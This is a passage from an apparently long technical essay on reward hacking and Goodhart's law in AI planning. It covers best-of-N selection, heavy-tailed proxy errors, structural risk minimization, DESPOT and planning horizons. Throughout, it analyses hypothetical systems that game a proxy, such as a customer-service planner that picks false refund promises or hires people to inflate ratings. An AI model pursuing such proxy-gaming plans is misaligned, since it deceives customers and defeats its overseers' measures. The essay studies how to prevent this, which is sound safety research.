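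Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four patterns for such methods: true value rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They present a theorem that best-of-N always follows one of these. The theorem holds if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, but not in general. Suppose that plans are worth 0 if their scores are in the bottom half, or in the top thousandth but below the top millionth, and that all other plans are worth 1. Expected value is then about 0.99 with ten candidates, 0.01 with ten thousand and almost 1 with ten million. A developer who tunes N by looking for a peak should therefore be careful about assuming there is only one.

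### Light and heavy tails

Exploits are isolated plans with huge errors. Large errors can also come from a smooth distribution, and then the result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A normally distributed error is about 110 times as likely to exceed four standard deviations as five. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common. If the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, an error is only about twice as likely to exceed four as five.

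In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze how the expected true value of accepted plans changes as the minimum proxy score for acceptance rises. They assume that the proxy's error is independent of true value. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit. But if the error has a heavy tail and true value a sufficiently lighter one, expected true value returns to the average for the base distribution. An extreme error is then the most likely cause of a very high score, so such a score is almost no evidence of high true value. They call this result catastrophic, although the chosen plan is no worse on average than one picked at random from the base distribution.

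El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponentially distributed error, expected true value rises and then levels off as selection gets stricter. With a power-law error, it rises at first, then drops sharply and ends up back at the average of 0.5. They derive a rough rule for how selective one can be with errors like these. If the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.9, which is high by the standards of most social science, selecting fewer than about the top 49 percent can be counterproductive, so only a very mild search is safe. A correlation of 0.99 allows selecting the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires 0.99995. For log-normal errors, their numerical results suggest that true value rises, falls and rises again, though they haven't proved it.

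A designer could limit the proxy to a fixed range, which rules out heavy tails in the score. Wahi's example shows that a limited range doesn't prevent harm. The limit can also introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose rewards stop at some maximum and minimum, so that huge gains or losses beyond those limits wouldn't change its reward.

### Errors that depend on true value

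The main objection to these results is that error is rarely independent of value. If a plan deceives customers, the deception both raises its score and lowers its value. Kwa and colleagues accept the objection and offer evidence for it. They used one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. By their theorem, optimization should be safe when errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Yet Gao and colleagues had found in 2023 that true reward falls when a system optimizes a learned reward too hard. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value depend on each other.

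The good results can fail when the proxy's error depends on a plan's true value. Kwa and colleagues consider true values with a standard normal distribution and a proxy that is exactly right for every plan whose value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Within that range, the proxy adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. This proxy is more accurate than one that adds the same error to every plan, but it is much worse for an extensive search, because very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre plans with large positive errors. As the score rises, expected true value tends to 1, because the mediocre plans with values closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Kwa and colleagues say it tends to 0, but their argument still holds, since expected true value would grow without limit if every plan had the same error distribution.

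*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when true value and error are jointly normal and true value varies more than the error, expected true value keeps rising with the proxy threshold, whatever the correlation between the two. The paper also constructs a case with a heavy-tailed error in which large errors occur mainly where true value is low. True value in this case is always positive and averages 1. As the threshold m rises, expected true value shrinks roughly as 1/m² for one version of the error and as 1/m³ for another with a lighter tail. A lighter tail therefore makes this case worse, although it helps when the error is independent of true value.

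El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even more extreme case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but a thicker tail for worse plans. As the threshold rises, expected true value falls without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance separately for good and bad plans would not reveal this problem. The outcome depends on how the proxy behaves on the few plans that a wide search would select, and samples of ordinary plans contain very few of those.

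### When people respond to the score

Some systematic error appears only once the score is in use, because people change their behavior to raise it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work out an example for penalized regression, a close relative of SRM. (Charles Goodhart is the economist whose remark became the law.)

Suppose a lender fits a linear formula to honest records of past borrowers, keeping the sum of the squared coefficients down to a limit t. It then publishes the formula. A new applicant can raise any input by an amount x at a cost of cx²/2, and wants the highest predicted outcome after subtracting the cost. For an input with coefficient β, the extra prediction is βx, and the applicant does best by choosing x = β/c. This raises the prediction by β²/c. Over all the inputs, the prediction ends up too high by

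sum of squared coefficients / c = t/c

With t = 1 and c = 2, the prediction is too high by 0.5, and halving t halves the error. A tighter limit therefore reduces this systematic error too, whatever the sample size, because smaller coefficients make manipulation less rewarding. A lender who sets t by testing the formula on honest records will miss this benefit. A larger set of honest records usually justifies a looser limit, so the error t/c can grow as the lender collects more data.

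In this model, a lender that knows c can do better than tighten the limit. It can subtract t/c from every prediction, which makes the formula as accurate as it was on unmanipulated data. Applicants still manipulate their inputs, because anyone who stopped would get a lower prediction, and each bears a cost of t/2c for no benefit. The lender doesn't bear that cost, and Hennessy and Goodhart prove that the lender sets a weaker penalty than a planner who took it into account would.

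The subtraction works because every applicant gains the same amount. If manipulation costs depend on the percentage by which an applicant changes an input, the lender has to lower the coefficients instead of subtracting a fixed amount. If manipulation is easier for some applicants than for others, the ranking changes. With t = 1, an applicant with c = 1 gains one point and an applicant with c = 4 gains a quarter of a point, so subtracting the same amount from both doesn't remove the difference.

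## Choosing the nested classes of plans

Polynomials can be ordered by degree and decision trees by depth, but plans have no obvious order. Anyone who applies structural risk minimization (SRM) to an AI system therefore has to decide which plans go into the early classes, where the penalty is low, and which go into the later ones.

### What a designer could count

One option is to count the bits in the program that carries out a plan. Demski's proposal, *Structural Risk Minimization*, lists programs in lexicographic order, and weights based on length serve the same purpose. The designer must fix a programming language beforehand but doesn't need to know what the plans do, so the count doesn't measure their consequences. For example, calling a command built into the language takes a few bytes, whether the command prints a line of text or empties a bank account.

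A designer could instead count decision points, the places in a plan where the system observes something and chooses what to do next. Some planners in use already penalize each one. The count depends on which observations and actions someone has listed, and it is misleading when some actions do much more than others. If an engineer writes 50 decisions into a script and lists the script as a single action, a plan that had 50 decision points now has one.

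The planning horizon is how far ahead the system looks when it compares plans. Arumugam and colleagues shorten it by lowering the discount factor γ. For a fixed reward function, they count the policies that would be optimal in at least one possible environment. When γ is 0, the system considers only the immediate reward, and there is only one such policy. As γ approaches 1, the count can rise to include every possible policy. In small random environments with ten states and two actions, they estimate that the count grows roughly as 11e^γ − 10. That gives about 8 policies at γ = 0.5 and 20 at γ = 0.99, out of a possible 1,024.

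A short horizon makes sense if the system's model of the world becomes less accurate further into the future, or if dangerous plans need many steps to succeed. It backfires when a plan scores well on the proxy early and does its damage later. In the earlier example, the company's customers rate a conversation as soon as it ends. A system that looks no further than the rating will still favor promising a refund that never arrives, and it will overlook an honest plan that takes a week to satisfy the customer.

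A related restriction is to force some randomness, as in an epsilon-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and its chosen action otherwise. Arumugam and colleagues reason that this randomness makes it harder to fit a policy to the errors in a model, and they find that the number of distinct optimal policies falls gradually as ε rises. With 20 actions and ε = 0.1, the policy takes its chosen action at each step 90.5 percent of the time, so a scheme that needs 50 exact steps in a row succeeds only 0.7 percent of the time. But an exploit that needs one step still succeeds 90.5 percent of the time. The designer must also know that random actions are harmless, as they are in most video games but not in a pharmacy.

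If a neural network represents the policy, the designer can define the classes by the number of hidden units, as Arumugam and colleagues do for a simulated moon lander. The classes are nested because a larger network can reproduce a smaller one by giving the extra units zero weight. This requires no knowledge of the task except in choosing the architecture. Limiting the number of units prevents fine distinctions between situations, but it doesn't rule out policies that need no distinctions, such as always pressing the same dangerous button.

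Tools and permissions are the most promising things to count when the aim is to avoid harm, because engineers often know what damage each permission makes possible. The first class might contain plans that only read files, the next might add plans that send messages, and later classes might add plans that spend money or run code. However, permissions have no obvious order, and it's unclear whether sending messages to strangers should come before or after spending $100. A designer can avoid choosing an order by giving every combination of permissions its own class and an equal weight. Ten permissions make 1,024 combinations, which adds ln 1,024, or about 6.9, under the square root in the penalty. A class may also allow more than its permissions suggest, because a system that can write code and connect to the internet can obtain many other tools, and a system that can only send messages can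 still persuade a person to do what it can't.

A trusted base policy can supply weights too, with larger ones for the plans it would be likelier to carry out.

### The same six plans in two orders

SRM's guarantee gives no reason to prefer any of these orderings, because it holds for every ordering that the designer fixes before seeing the data, including one that begins with the worst plan available. Capacity gives no reason either, because it is a property of a whole class, not of individual plans. Sterkenburg points out that a class of a few very complicated models still has low capacity. Likewise, a class of just two disastrous plans has a capacity of ln 2.

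Suppose the company tries six plans for handling complaints on 200 test customers each. A plan's measured error is the share of customers who give it a poor rating. Each plan forms its own class, and the weights are 1/2 for the first plan, 1/4 for the second, and so on down to 1/64. By the formula that Sutherland gives for weights on single models, the plan in place j then has the penalty

√( ln(1/weight) / 2m ) = √( j ln 2 / 400 )

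The first ordering ranks the plans by their number of words. The second ranks them by how much of the company's money they could commit without anyone's approval, and puts shorter plans first when there is a tie.

| Plan | Measured error | Place by length | Total | Place by money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise refunds | 0.10 | 1 | **0.142** | 5 | 0.193 |
| Apologize to everyone | 0.30 | 2 | 0.359 | 1 | 0.342 |
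| Hire someone to raise ratings | 0.13 | 3 | 0.202 | 6 | 0.232 |
| Pass every complaint to a person | 0.18 | 4 | 0.263 | 2 | 0.239 |
| Answer from the help pages, and pass the rest to a person | 0.11 | 5 | 0.203 | 3 | **0.182** |
| Refund purchases under $20, answer from the help pages, and pass the rest to a person | 0.12 | 6 | 0.222 | 4 | 0.203 |

SRM selects the false promise when the plans are ordered by length and the help pages when they are ordered by money. Both choices come with a valid guarantee. Adding the part of the penalty that depends on δ, which is 0.087 for δ = 0.05, bounds the long-run share of poor ratings at 0.228 for the false promise and 0.269 for the help pages. The worse plan has the better guarantee because the guarantee concerns only ratings.

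More data would again undo the protection. If the measured errors stayed the same, SRM would select the false promise under the second ordering too once there were more than about 880 customers per plan. This ordering also depends on someone knowing that a promise can commit the company's money. A technical list of permissions wouldn't show this, because an apology and a promise both require only permission to send a message.

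### Sterkenburg's defence of simplicity

Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty in model selection, where it's hard to see why a learner should put simple models first if every ordering brings its own guarantee. John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. On his view, trying low-degree curves first works well in a domain only because the processes that produce such curves are stronger or more probable there. Sterkenburg also discusses a comparison by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues between SRM over a simple and a complex class and empirical risk minimization (ERM) over both classes together. The bounds favor SRM if the truth lies in the simple class and ERM if it lies in the complex one.

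Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees depend on the ordering but denies that a preference for simplicity must rest on a belief that the truth is simple. A learner wants to choose a model that is nearly the best available, and wants the measured error to indicate how good that model is. ERM guarantees neither when the class of models is too rich. To get either guarantee, the learner has to divide the rich class into a sequence of simpler ones and apply a penalty that grows along the sequence. The preference for simplicity is therefore a means of getting a guarantee, and the argument holds even if the best model is complicated.

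He first considers a weaker version of this argument. With suitable classes, SRM approaches the lowest possible error as data accumulate, whatever the order of the classes, while ERM over all of them may not. But SRM can converge arbitrarily slowly. In some settings, a learner that memorizes its examples and answers "no" to everything else also approaches the lowest possible error, so this property is a weak reason to use SRM.

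The stronger version concerns a sample of fixed size. Sterkenburg takes 100 nested classes whose VC dimensions run from 1 to 100, each with an equal weight. Up to a shared constant, the error term in the guarantee is

ERM on the largest class: √( (100 + ln(1/δ)) / m )

SRM, if the best model is in class k: √( (k + ln 100 + ln(1/δ)) / m )

At δ = 0.05, SRM's error term is 29 percent of ERM's if the best model is in the first class, 56 percent if it is in the 25th, and 102 percent if it is in the last. A learner who uses SRM gains a lot if an early class is good and loses little otherwise, which Sterkenburg calls luckiness.

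A small loss is little reassurance to a learner who already found ERM's guarantee too weak, so the argument also needs the second guarantee, which Sterkenburg calls "what you see is what you get". Under this guarantee, measured error in an early class is close to true error. If SRM selects a model there with a low measured error, the learner has reason to trust it. If the measured error is high, the learner has reason to think that the early classes don't suit the problem and can start over. Selecting a model from a late class suggests the same poor match, since the model's fit had to outweigh a large penalty.

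### Whether the defence extends to avoiding harm

Much of this argument also applies to plans if the labels record the harm. If people marked every false promise as a wrong decision, the plan's measured error would be close to 1, and the system would reject it even if it came first in the ordering. A poor ordering would mean only that the company needed more labelled cases, and the company could discover this before the system dealt with real customers. If the designers then drew up new classes, they would need fresh cases, because they would have already seen the old ones.

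The argument fails when the proxy has a systematic error. The company sees only ratings, so the false promise, which raises them, produces a low measured error in an early class. Sterkenburg's learner would take that as a sign of good luck. The harm can also be greater. With the 100 classes above, bad luck made the error term 2 percent larger, but an ordering that puts an exploit near the front can do as much damage as the exploit itself. The learner can start over only if someone notices the harm and can still undo it. This doesn't refute Sterkenburg, who limits his argument to accurate prediction under a stable distribution.

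Norton's view is therefore the better guide for avoiding harm that the proxy misses. The ordering protects people only if it matches the facts about which plans are dangerous.

### Short plans that reach far

Writing plans in a better programming language wouldn't make their length a good measure of how dangerous they are. Instructions such as "run this program" and "hire someone to do it" are only a few words long, but their effects depend on the program and the person.

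A short instruction can still be dangerous, as the earlier best-of-N example shows. When one in every 1,000 plans is an exploit, "Draw 4 candidates and carry out the one with the highest score" is a reasonable instruction. Changing the 4 to 1,000 makes it only three digits longer, but disastrous on average.

The statistical guarantee still holds under this kind of delegation. An instruction to run a certain planner is a single fixed policy, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as to any other, provided the planner doesn't use the labelled cases. But the penalty no longer limits the search for high proxy scores, because that search now happens inside one plan. Even if the first class contains only this plan, the gap between its proxy score and its true value can be as large as the planner can find.

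Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes a similar problem with satisficing agents, which accept any plan that is good enough. Such an agent may accept a plan to build another agent that maximizes, since that may be good enough. Arbital allows an exception for systems that think only with fixed, known algorithms that don't maximize, and whose plans don't set up any computation more complicated than a pocket calculator.

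If the designer can inspect the code a plan uses, they could count the length of everything the plan calls and the number of candidates that any program within it compares. Nobody can count in advance what a hired person will think of, so a plan that hires people or enlists another AI system belongs in a late class, even if it can be written in three words.

A penalty on length can also discourage safeguards. The two longest plans in the table are long because they specify what the system should handle itself and when it should pass a complaint to a person. "Refund everything" is shorter than a plan with a $20 limit, so it incurs a smaller penalty.

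### What a useful ordering needs

For any class of plans, the loss in true value is at most the approximation error plus twice the largest gap between proxy score and true value in the class. A useful ordering keeps that gap small in the early classes and lets it grow slowly as the approximation error falls. The figures below are for two cases, each with four nested classes and one serious exploit. The cases differ only in whether the designer puts the exploit in the last class or the first.

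| Class | Approximation cost | Largest gap, exploit last | Bound on loss | Largest gap, exploit first | Bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | **0.22** | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.30 | **0.68** |

When the exploit comes last, stopping at the third class is best and limits the loss to at most 0.22. When the exploit comes first, the gap is at its maximum from the start, so widening the search can only improve the bound, and the bound doesn't justify restricting the system.

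The classes should also grow gradually. Arumugam and colleagues make this point about the number of policies, which is most useful as a guide if it doesn't jump. If one step adds most of the good plans together with most of the exploits, the designer has to choose between a system that does very little and one with hardly any limit.

For a small class, people can find the largest gap by measuring the true value of every plan. They can't do this for a class of a million plans, but some limits cap the losses from every plan in the class. If the system can't pay out more than $20 per customer, no plan can lose more than that per customer through refunds, however many plans the class contains.

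### Classes from law and policy

Law, ethics and politics often restrict plans outside AI before anyone looks at the data. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, 2018) adapts SRM to this situation in a method called penalized welfare maximization. An official has to decide who receives a treatment, such as job training, based on people's recorded characteristics, but only some rules for deciding are acceptable. A school, for example, might require higher grades for a scholarship from students whose parents earn more.

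Let G be the set of characteristics that qualify a person for treatment. The official has data from an experiment, which give each person's characteristics X, whether the person received the treatment (D = 1) or not (D = 0), and the outcome Y. The chance that a person with characteristics X received the treatment in the experiment is e(X). The official wants the acceptable rule with the highest value of

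W(G) = E[ ( YD / e(X) − Y(1 − D) / (1 − e(X)) ) × 1{X in G} ]

The last factor is 1 for people who qualify and 0 for everyone else. Dividing by the chances corrects for the sizes of the two groups. If the experiment treated one person in five, each treated person's outcome counts five times. W(G) is the gain from treating those who qualify, averaged over the whole population.

The proxy is the same average over the n people in the experiment, written W_n(G). In each class k, the official finds the rule Ĝ_k with the highest W_n, which is what ERM would do. Let W* be the most that any acceptable rule can achieve, and W*_k the most that a rule in class k can achieve. The expected regret, or shortfall from W*, splits into two parts:

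W* − E[W(Ĝ_k)] = ( W*_k − E[W(Ĝ_k)] ) + ( W* − W*_k )

The first part is estimation error and the second is approximation error. To balance them, the official chooses the class with the highest

W_n(Ĝ_k) − C_n(k) − √(k/n)

where C_n(k) estimates how much the rule from class k overfits. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan prove an oracle inequality for the result. Its expected regret is at most

min over k of { E[C_n(k)] + (W* − W*_k) + √(k/n) } + √( (ln Δ + 1) / 2c₀n )

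Δ and c₀ are constants that don't depend on n. The official therefore does nearly as well as someone who knew in advance which class offered the best balance. The proof assumes that outcomes are bounded, though the bounds needn't be known, that everyone had at least some minimum chance of being in either group, and that treatment in the experiment was as good as random among people with the same characteristics.

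The more practical of the two penalties can be computed without a formula for capacity. The official fits a rule in each class on one part of the sample, and sets C_n(k) to the amount by which the rule's average gain drops on the other part. Subtracting this penalty from the gain on the first part leaves the gain on the second, so the official chooses the rule that does best on the second part, after subtracting a small term that grows with k. This makes ordinary validation on held-back data a form of SRM.

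Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's *Supplement to "Model Selection for Treatment Choice"* (2021) tests the method in a simulation with five characteristics, of which only two matter for deciding whom to treat. The classes contain threshold rules that use none of the characteristics, one of them, and so on up to all five. Over 1,000 runs, the penalized method had 19.8 percent less regret on average than a rule fitted with all five. An official who knew beforehand to use two characteristics would have had 34 percent less regret, so the penalty provided more than half the benefit of knowing the right class.

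The supplement also uses data from a randomized study of job training in the United States. The rules could use a person's education and past earnings, but could not favor people with more of either, since a program for the well-off might be politically impossible. On the half of the data used for fitting, average later earnings were higher under the rule without a penalty ($16,522) than under the penalized rule ($16,221). On the other half, they were higher under the penalized rule ($16,402 against $16,272), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Training the same share of people at random did about as well ($16,394). The results are consistent with the penalty reducing overfitting, but they provide no evidence that choosing people by these rules was better than choosing them at random.

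An AI developer could divide the work in the same way. Law, ethics and company policy would determine which plans are acceptable, the designer would arrange those plans into classes, and data would determine how far to search. A ban on promises that the company won't keep excludes the false refund at any sample size, whereas a penalty that shrinks with more data eventually allows it. The data would still only correct for sampling error, because Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan treat the measured outcome as what the official really wants. Existing rules also mainly cover plans that people have thought of, so a system that searches widely may find a harmful plan that nobody has forbidden.

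## Planners that already penalize large plans or policy classes

Planning researchers have used restrictions like these for years, mostly in simulated robots and games. Some planners subtract a penalty for each decision point in a plan, and others look less far ahead than their task requires.

### DESPOT and its sampled futures

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner for an agent that can't observe everything relevant to its task. A robot chasing a hidden target, for example, has only a probability for each place the target might be. The planner, also called DESPOT, picks one action, waits for the next observation and then plans again. Its developers have run it on a self-driving golf cart among pedestrians.

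With 5 actions and 30 possible observations, there are about 6 × 10^21 ways the next ten steps could go. DESPOT reduces this number by sampling K scenarios. Each scenario fixes a starting state and the random numbers that determine every chance event, so the same actions always have the same result in that scenario. The planner considers only observations that occur in at least one scenario. With K = 500, that leaves at most about 5 billion ten-step histories, and the planner explores only the promising ones.

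A policy in DESPOT is a tree. Each decision point specifies one action and then branches according to what the robot observes next. Where the tree ends, the robot follows a simple default policy, such as always moving north. The size of the tree, written |π|, is its number of decision points, so a policy that follows the default from the start has size 0. The proxy score V̂ is the policy's average total reward over the K scenarios, with later rewards discounted. The true value V is the expected total reward over all possible scenarios.

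A large tree can overfit the sampled scenarios. For example, if only five scenarios reach a branch and the path ahead happens to be clear in all five, the best-scoring tree sends the robot ahead at that branch, even if the path is usually blocked.

### The penalty for each decision point

Ye and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − τ, every policy tree satisfies

V ≥ (1 − α)/(1 + α) × V̂ − R / ((1 + α)(1 − γ)) × ( ln(4/τ) + |π| ln(KDAZ) ) / (αK)

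R is the largest one-step reward after shifting all rewards to be non-negative, and γ is the discount factor. D is the maximum depth of the tree, A is the number of actions, and Z is the number of possible observations. The theorem holds for any α between 0 and 1.

The proof follows structural risk minimization (SRM). There are at most i^(i−2) × (AZ)^i trees with i decision points, and the logarithm of this number grows only slightly faster than i. The proof assigns a total failure probability of τ/(2i²) to the trees of size i and divides it equally among them, so the total over all sizes is less than τ. It then replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a bound whose correction shrinks as 1/K instead of 1/√K. The drawback is a weaker guarantee, because the factor in front of V̂ is one third at α = 1/2, and the theorem then guarantees at most a third of the estimated value.

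After dropping the terms that are the same for every tree and rescaling, the planner maximizes

V̂ − λ|π|, where λ = R ln(KDAZ) / ( α(1 − α)(1 − γ)K )

As in model selection, the guarantee compares the planner's policy with any other policy, and it is stronger when the other policy is small. The number of scenarios needed to perform nearly as well as a policy of size |π| is roughly proportional to |π| ln(|π|AZ). A planner can therefore do well in a huge problem if some small policy tree is nearly optimal.

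Suppose the planner has three candidates:

| Policy | Estimated value | Size | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Small tree | 12 | 3 | **11.1** | 11.7 |
| Large tree | 13.5 | 12 | 9.9 | **12.3** |

At λ = 0.3, the small tree scores highest and the large tree scores below the default policy. Because λ shrinks roughly as 1/K, about three times as many scenarios would justify λ = 0.1, at which the large tree scores highest. The two trees score equally at λ = 0.17, and above λ = 0.67 the planner would use neither.

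The planner doesn't have to list all the trees to find the best one. It can work backwards from the ends of the tree and calculate the best total at each point b:

best(b) = the larger of
- share × γ^depth × value of the default policy from b
- the highest, over all actions, of: reward at b − λ + sum of best(next point) over the observations that follow

The share is the fraction of scenarios that reach b, and the reward at b is discounted and weighted in the same way. The planner therefore adds a subtree only if doing so improves the average by at least λ per decision point in the subtree.

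This rule is strictest in parts of the plan that few scenarios reach. Suppose 10 of 500 scenarios reach a point five steps ahead, and one more decision there would gain 5 points over the default policy. With γ = 0.95, the gain is worth 0.02 × 0.95⁵ × 5, or about 0.08, at the start of the plan. The planner adds the decision if λ is 0.01 but not if it is 0.1.

The penalty can also reduce computation. DESPOT computes an upper bound on how much any subtree could gain over the default policy, and stops extending a path when the penalties along it would equal or exceed that gain. Ye and colleagues prove that this pruning never removes a decision point from the tree with the best penalized value. Sutherland's search over model classes also stops early when the penalty would outweigh any possible gain.

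### Tests with and without the penalty

Ye and colleagues chose λ by trying 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on separate training runs and keeping the value that worked best for each task, rather than calculating it from the theorem. The theorem's value would have been too large to be useful. In Tag, where a robot chases a target around a grid, rewards range from −10 to 10 and the planner uses 500 scenarios. Even with the most favorable α, the formula gives a λ of about 50, more than any decision in Tag could be worth. The tuned value was 0.01, and the formula would give a value that small only with about four million scenarios.

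The comparison in *DESPOT* covers seven tasks, including these five:

| Task | Possible observations | Tuned λ | Reward with penalty | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 30 | 0.01 | −6.23 | −6.48 |
| Laser Tag | about 1.5 million | 0.01 | −8.45 | −9.95 |
| Pocman | 1,024 | 0.1 | 317.8 | 269.6 |
| Largest Rock Sample | 3 | 0 | 18.64 | 18.15 |
| Bridge Crossing | 1 | 0 | −7.40 | −7.40 |

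The penalty clearly helped in Laser Tag, where the robot locates itself with a noisy range finder, and in Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player can't see all the ghosts. It helped little or not at all in the other tasks, and tuning set λ to 0 in four of the seven tasks overall. The two Rock Sample scores differ by 0.49 although neither run used a penalty, so the smaller difference in Tag may be due to chance.

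Ye and colleagues attribute this pattern to the number of possible observations, because having more of them leaves fewer scenarios in each branch. They tested this explanation on a problem in which an adventurer is four cells away from a treasure worth between 101 and 150 points. Each move has a 50 percent chance of wrecking his vehicle, which loses him 10 points and ends the trip. He would reach the treasure only one time in 16, and driving straight for it loses about 2.7 points on average after discounting, so he should stay where he is. At each step, a sensor reports the treasure's value with 70 percent accuracy.

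When the treasure had two possible values, DESPOT without a penalty always recommended that the driver stay. With 50 possible values, it recommended driving in about half of 1,000 trials. After the first move, each sensor reading then had only about five scenarios, and for about half of the readings, the vehicle survived the remaining three moves in none of them. A policy tree can avoid many of the sampled crashes by stopping after those readings and driving on after the others. But the readings don't predict crashes, so this doesn't work on a real trip. The driver lost an average of 6.06 points without the penalty and none with it, because he stayed put.

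The adventurer is a favorable test for the penalty because the best policy is also one of the simplest. More importantly, DESPOT assumes that its simulator and reward are correct, so all of its error is sampling error. Suppose the golf cart's reward left out how much the cart frightens pedestrians when it passes close to them. Adding scenarios would justify a smaller λ, which allows larger trees, and the planner might then find more opportunities to pass close.

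### How a shorter horizon limits the choice of policies

Many planners have no accurate simulator and must estimate a model from data. Arumugam and colleagues call it "planner overfitting" when such a planner adapts its behavior to the errors in its model. Their experiments build on *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015), which studies planners that look less far ahead than the task requires.

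Suppose the real task has a discount factor of 0.99, and the planner can use a smaller one, γ. The planner observes n samples of what follows each action in each state, estimates the environment from them, and computes the best policy for that estimate. A small γ leaves the planner few policies to choose from, as Arumugam and colleagues showed by counting them.

Jiang and colleagues prove that this set of policies never loses a member as γ rises. Let A be the number of actions and S the number of states. Unless every state has the same highest reward, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies when γ is close enough to 1. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

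The set never loses a policy as γ grows, so the classes are nested, as SRM requires. To prove that no policy is lost, Jiang and colleagues take an environment in which some policy is best at a small γ, and slow the environment down so that every action often leaves the state unchanged. Planning in the slowed environment with a larger γ then ranks all policies in the same order as before, so the same policy is still best. For example, if actions have no effect 89 percent of the time, planning with γ = 0.9 gives the same ranking as planning in the original environment with γ = 0.5.

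The count depends on knowing the reward function. If the reward could vary too, any policy could be the best at any γ, and a shorter horizon wouldn't rule out any policies. Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound for estimated rewards, using Rademacher complexity in place of the count. In their simulations this measure rises with γ, but they haven't proved that it always does.

With a known reward, the value lost by planning with γ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

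(0.99 − γ)R / ((1 − 0.99)(1 − γ)) + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √( ln(2 × states × actions × policies / δ) / 2n )

The first term is the approximation cost of the short horizon, and it falls as γ rises. The second is the earlier bound on the effect of errors in the estimated environment, and it grows with γ. Arumugam and colleagues evaluated this bound for random problems with ten states, two actions and rewards of at most 1, using their estimate of how the number of policies grows. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

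| γ used for planning | First term | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 200,000 | Bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 90 | **95** | 91 | 90 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 169 | **77** | 62 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 475 | 106 | **47** |

No policy can lose more than 100, so most of these bounds guarantee almost nothing. Arumugam and colleagues report that an intermediate horizon minimizes the bound only between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples. Above 900,000, the full horizon is best. Below 50,000, they report that γ = 0 is best. The formula still gives a slightly lower bound for an intermediate γ, as the column for 10,000 samples shows, but the difference is too small to matter.

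### Planner overfitting in experiments

The trade-off appears in measured performance with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-state problems and gave the planner between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten random steps, an average of 2.5 to 25 samples for each action in each state. They repeated the test with 1,000 data sets for each problem and amount of data. As γ rose, the loss typically fell and then rose. The best γ increased with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99 on average. Arumugam and colleagues found the same U-shape when they repeated the experiment.

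The same pattern appears when the simulator is accurate but the planner can do only a limited number of simulated runs. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a widely used tree search, on a Rock Sample task with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs for each decision. UCT earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

Nobody knows the best γ beforehand, so Jiang and colleagues tried choosing it by cross-validation. They fitted a model to part of the data, planned with it, and scored the resulting policy in a model fitted to the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ at every sample size they tried. But the scores are biased because a model fitted to few samples makes the environment look less random than it is, and this bias may favor short-sighted policies.

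Arumugam and colleagues also restricted the planner to epsilon-greedy policies, which act at random with probability ε. Performance was again best at an intermediate ε, and the best ε fell as data increased. The curves nearly mirrored those for γ, which suggests that random actions may simply shorten the horizon. Their bounds support this idea. With a true discount factor of 0.99, they bound the loss from random actions at 91.7 times the largest reward when ε = 0.1, and the loss from reducing the discount factor by the same 10 percent, to 0.891, at 90.8 times.

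Their last experiment used Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land gently on a target. They collected 40,000 episodes of 200 steps, trained a neural network to predict what each action does, and then trained a policy inside this learned model. The policy was a network with a single hidden layer of between 1 and 2,000 units, and they averaged the results over 40 runs. As the policy network grew, performance kept improving in the learned model but fell in the real simulator beyond about 250 units.

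Lunar Lander is the most interesting of these cases for SRM because the model was trained on up to eight million steps. With that much data, the model's remaining errors may be partly systematic, caused by its small size or by data that don't cover the states a different policy would reach. The result suggests that a smaller policy class can help with systematic errors too. But Arumugam and colleagues found the turning point, near 250 units, by testing policies in the real simulator, not by predicting it from a capacity penalty.

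One suggestion is to allow more complex plans only where the model is accurate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a similar method, which learns how large the model's accumulated error is around each state and plans further ahead where that error is small. It learned much more efficiently than the methods it was compared against.

### More search in recent world models

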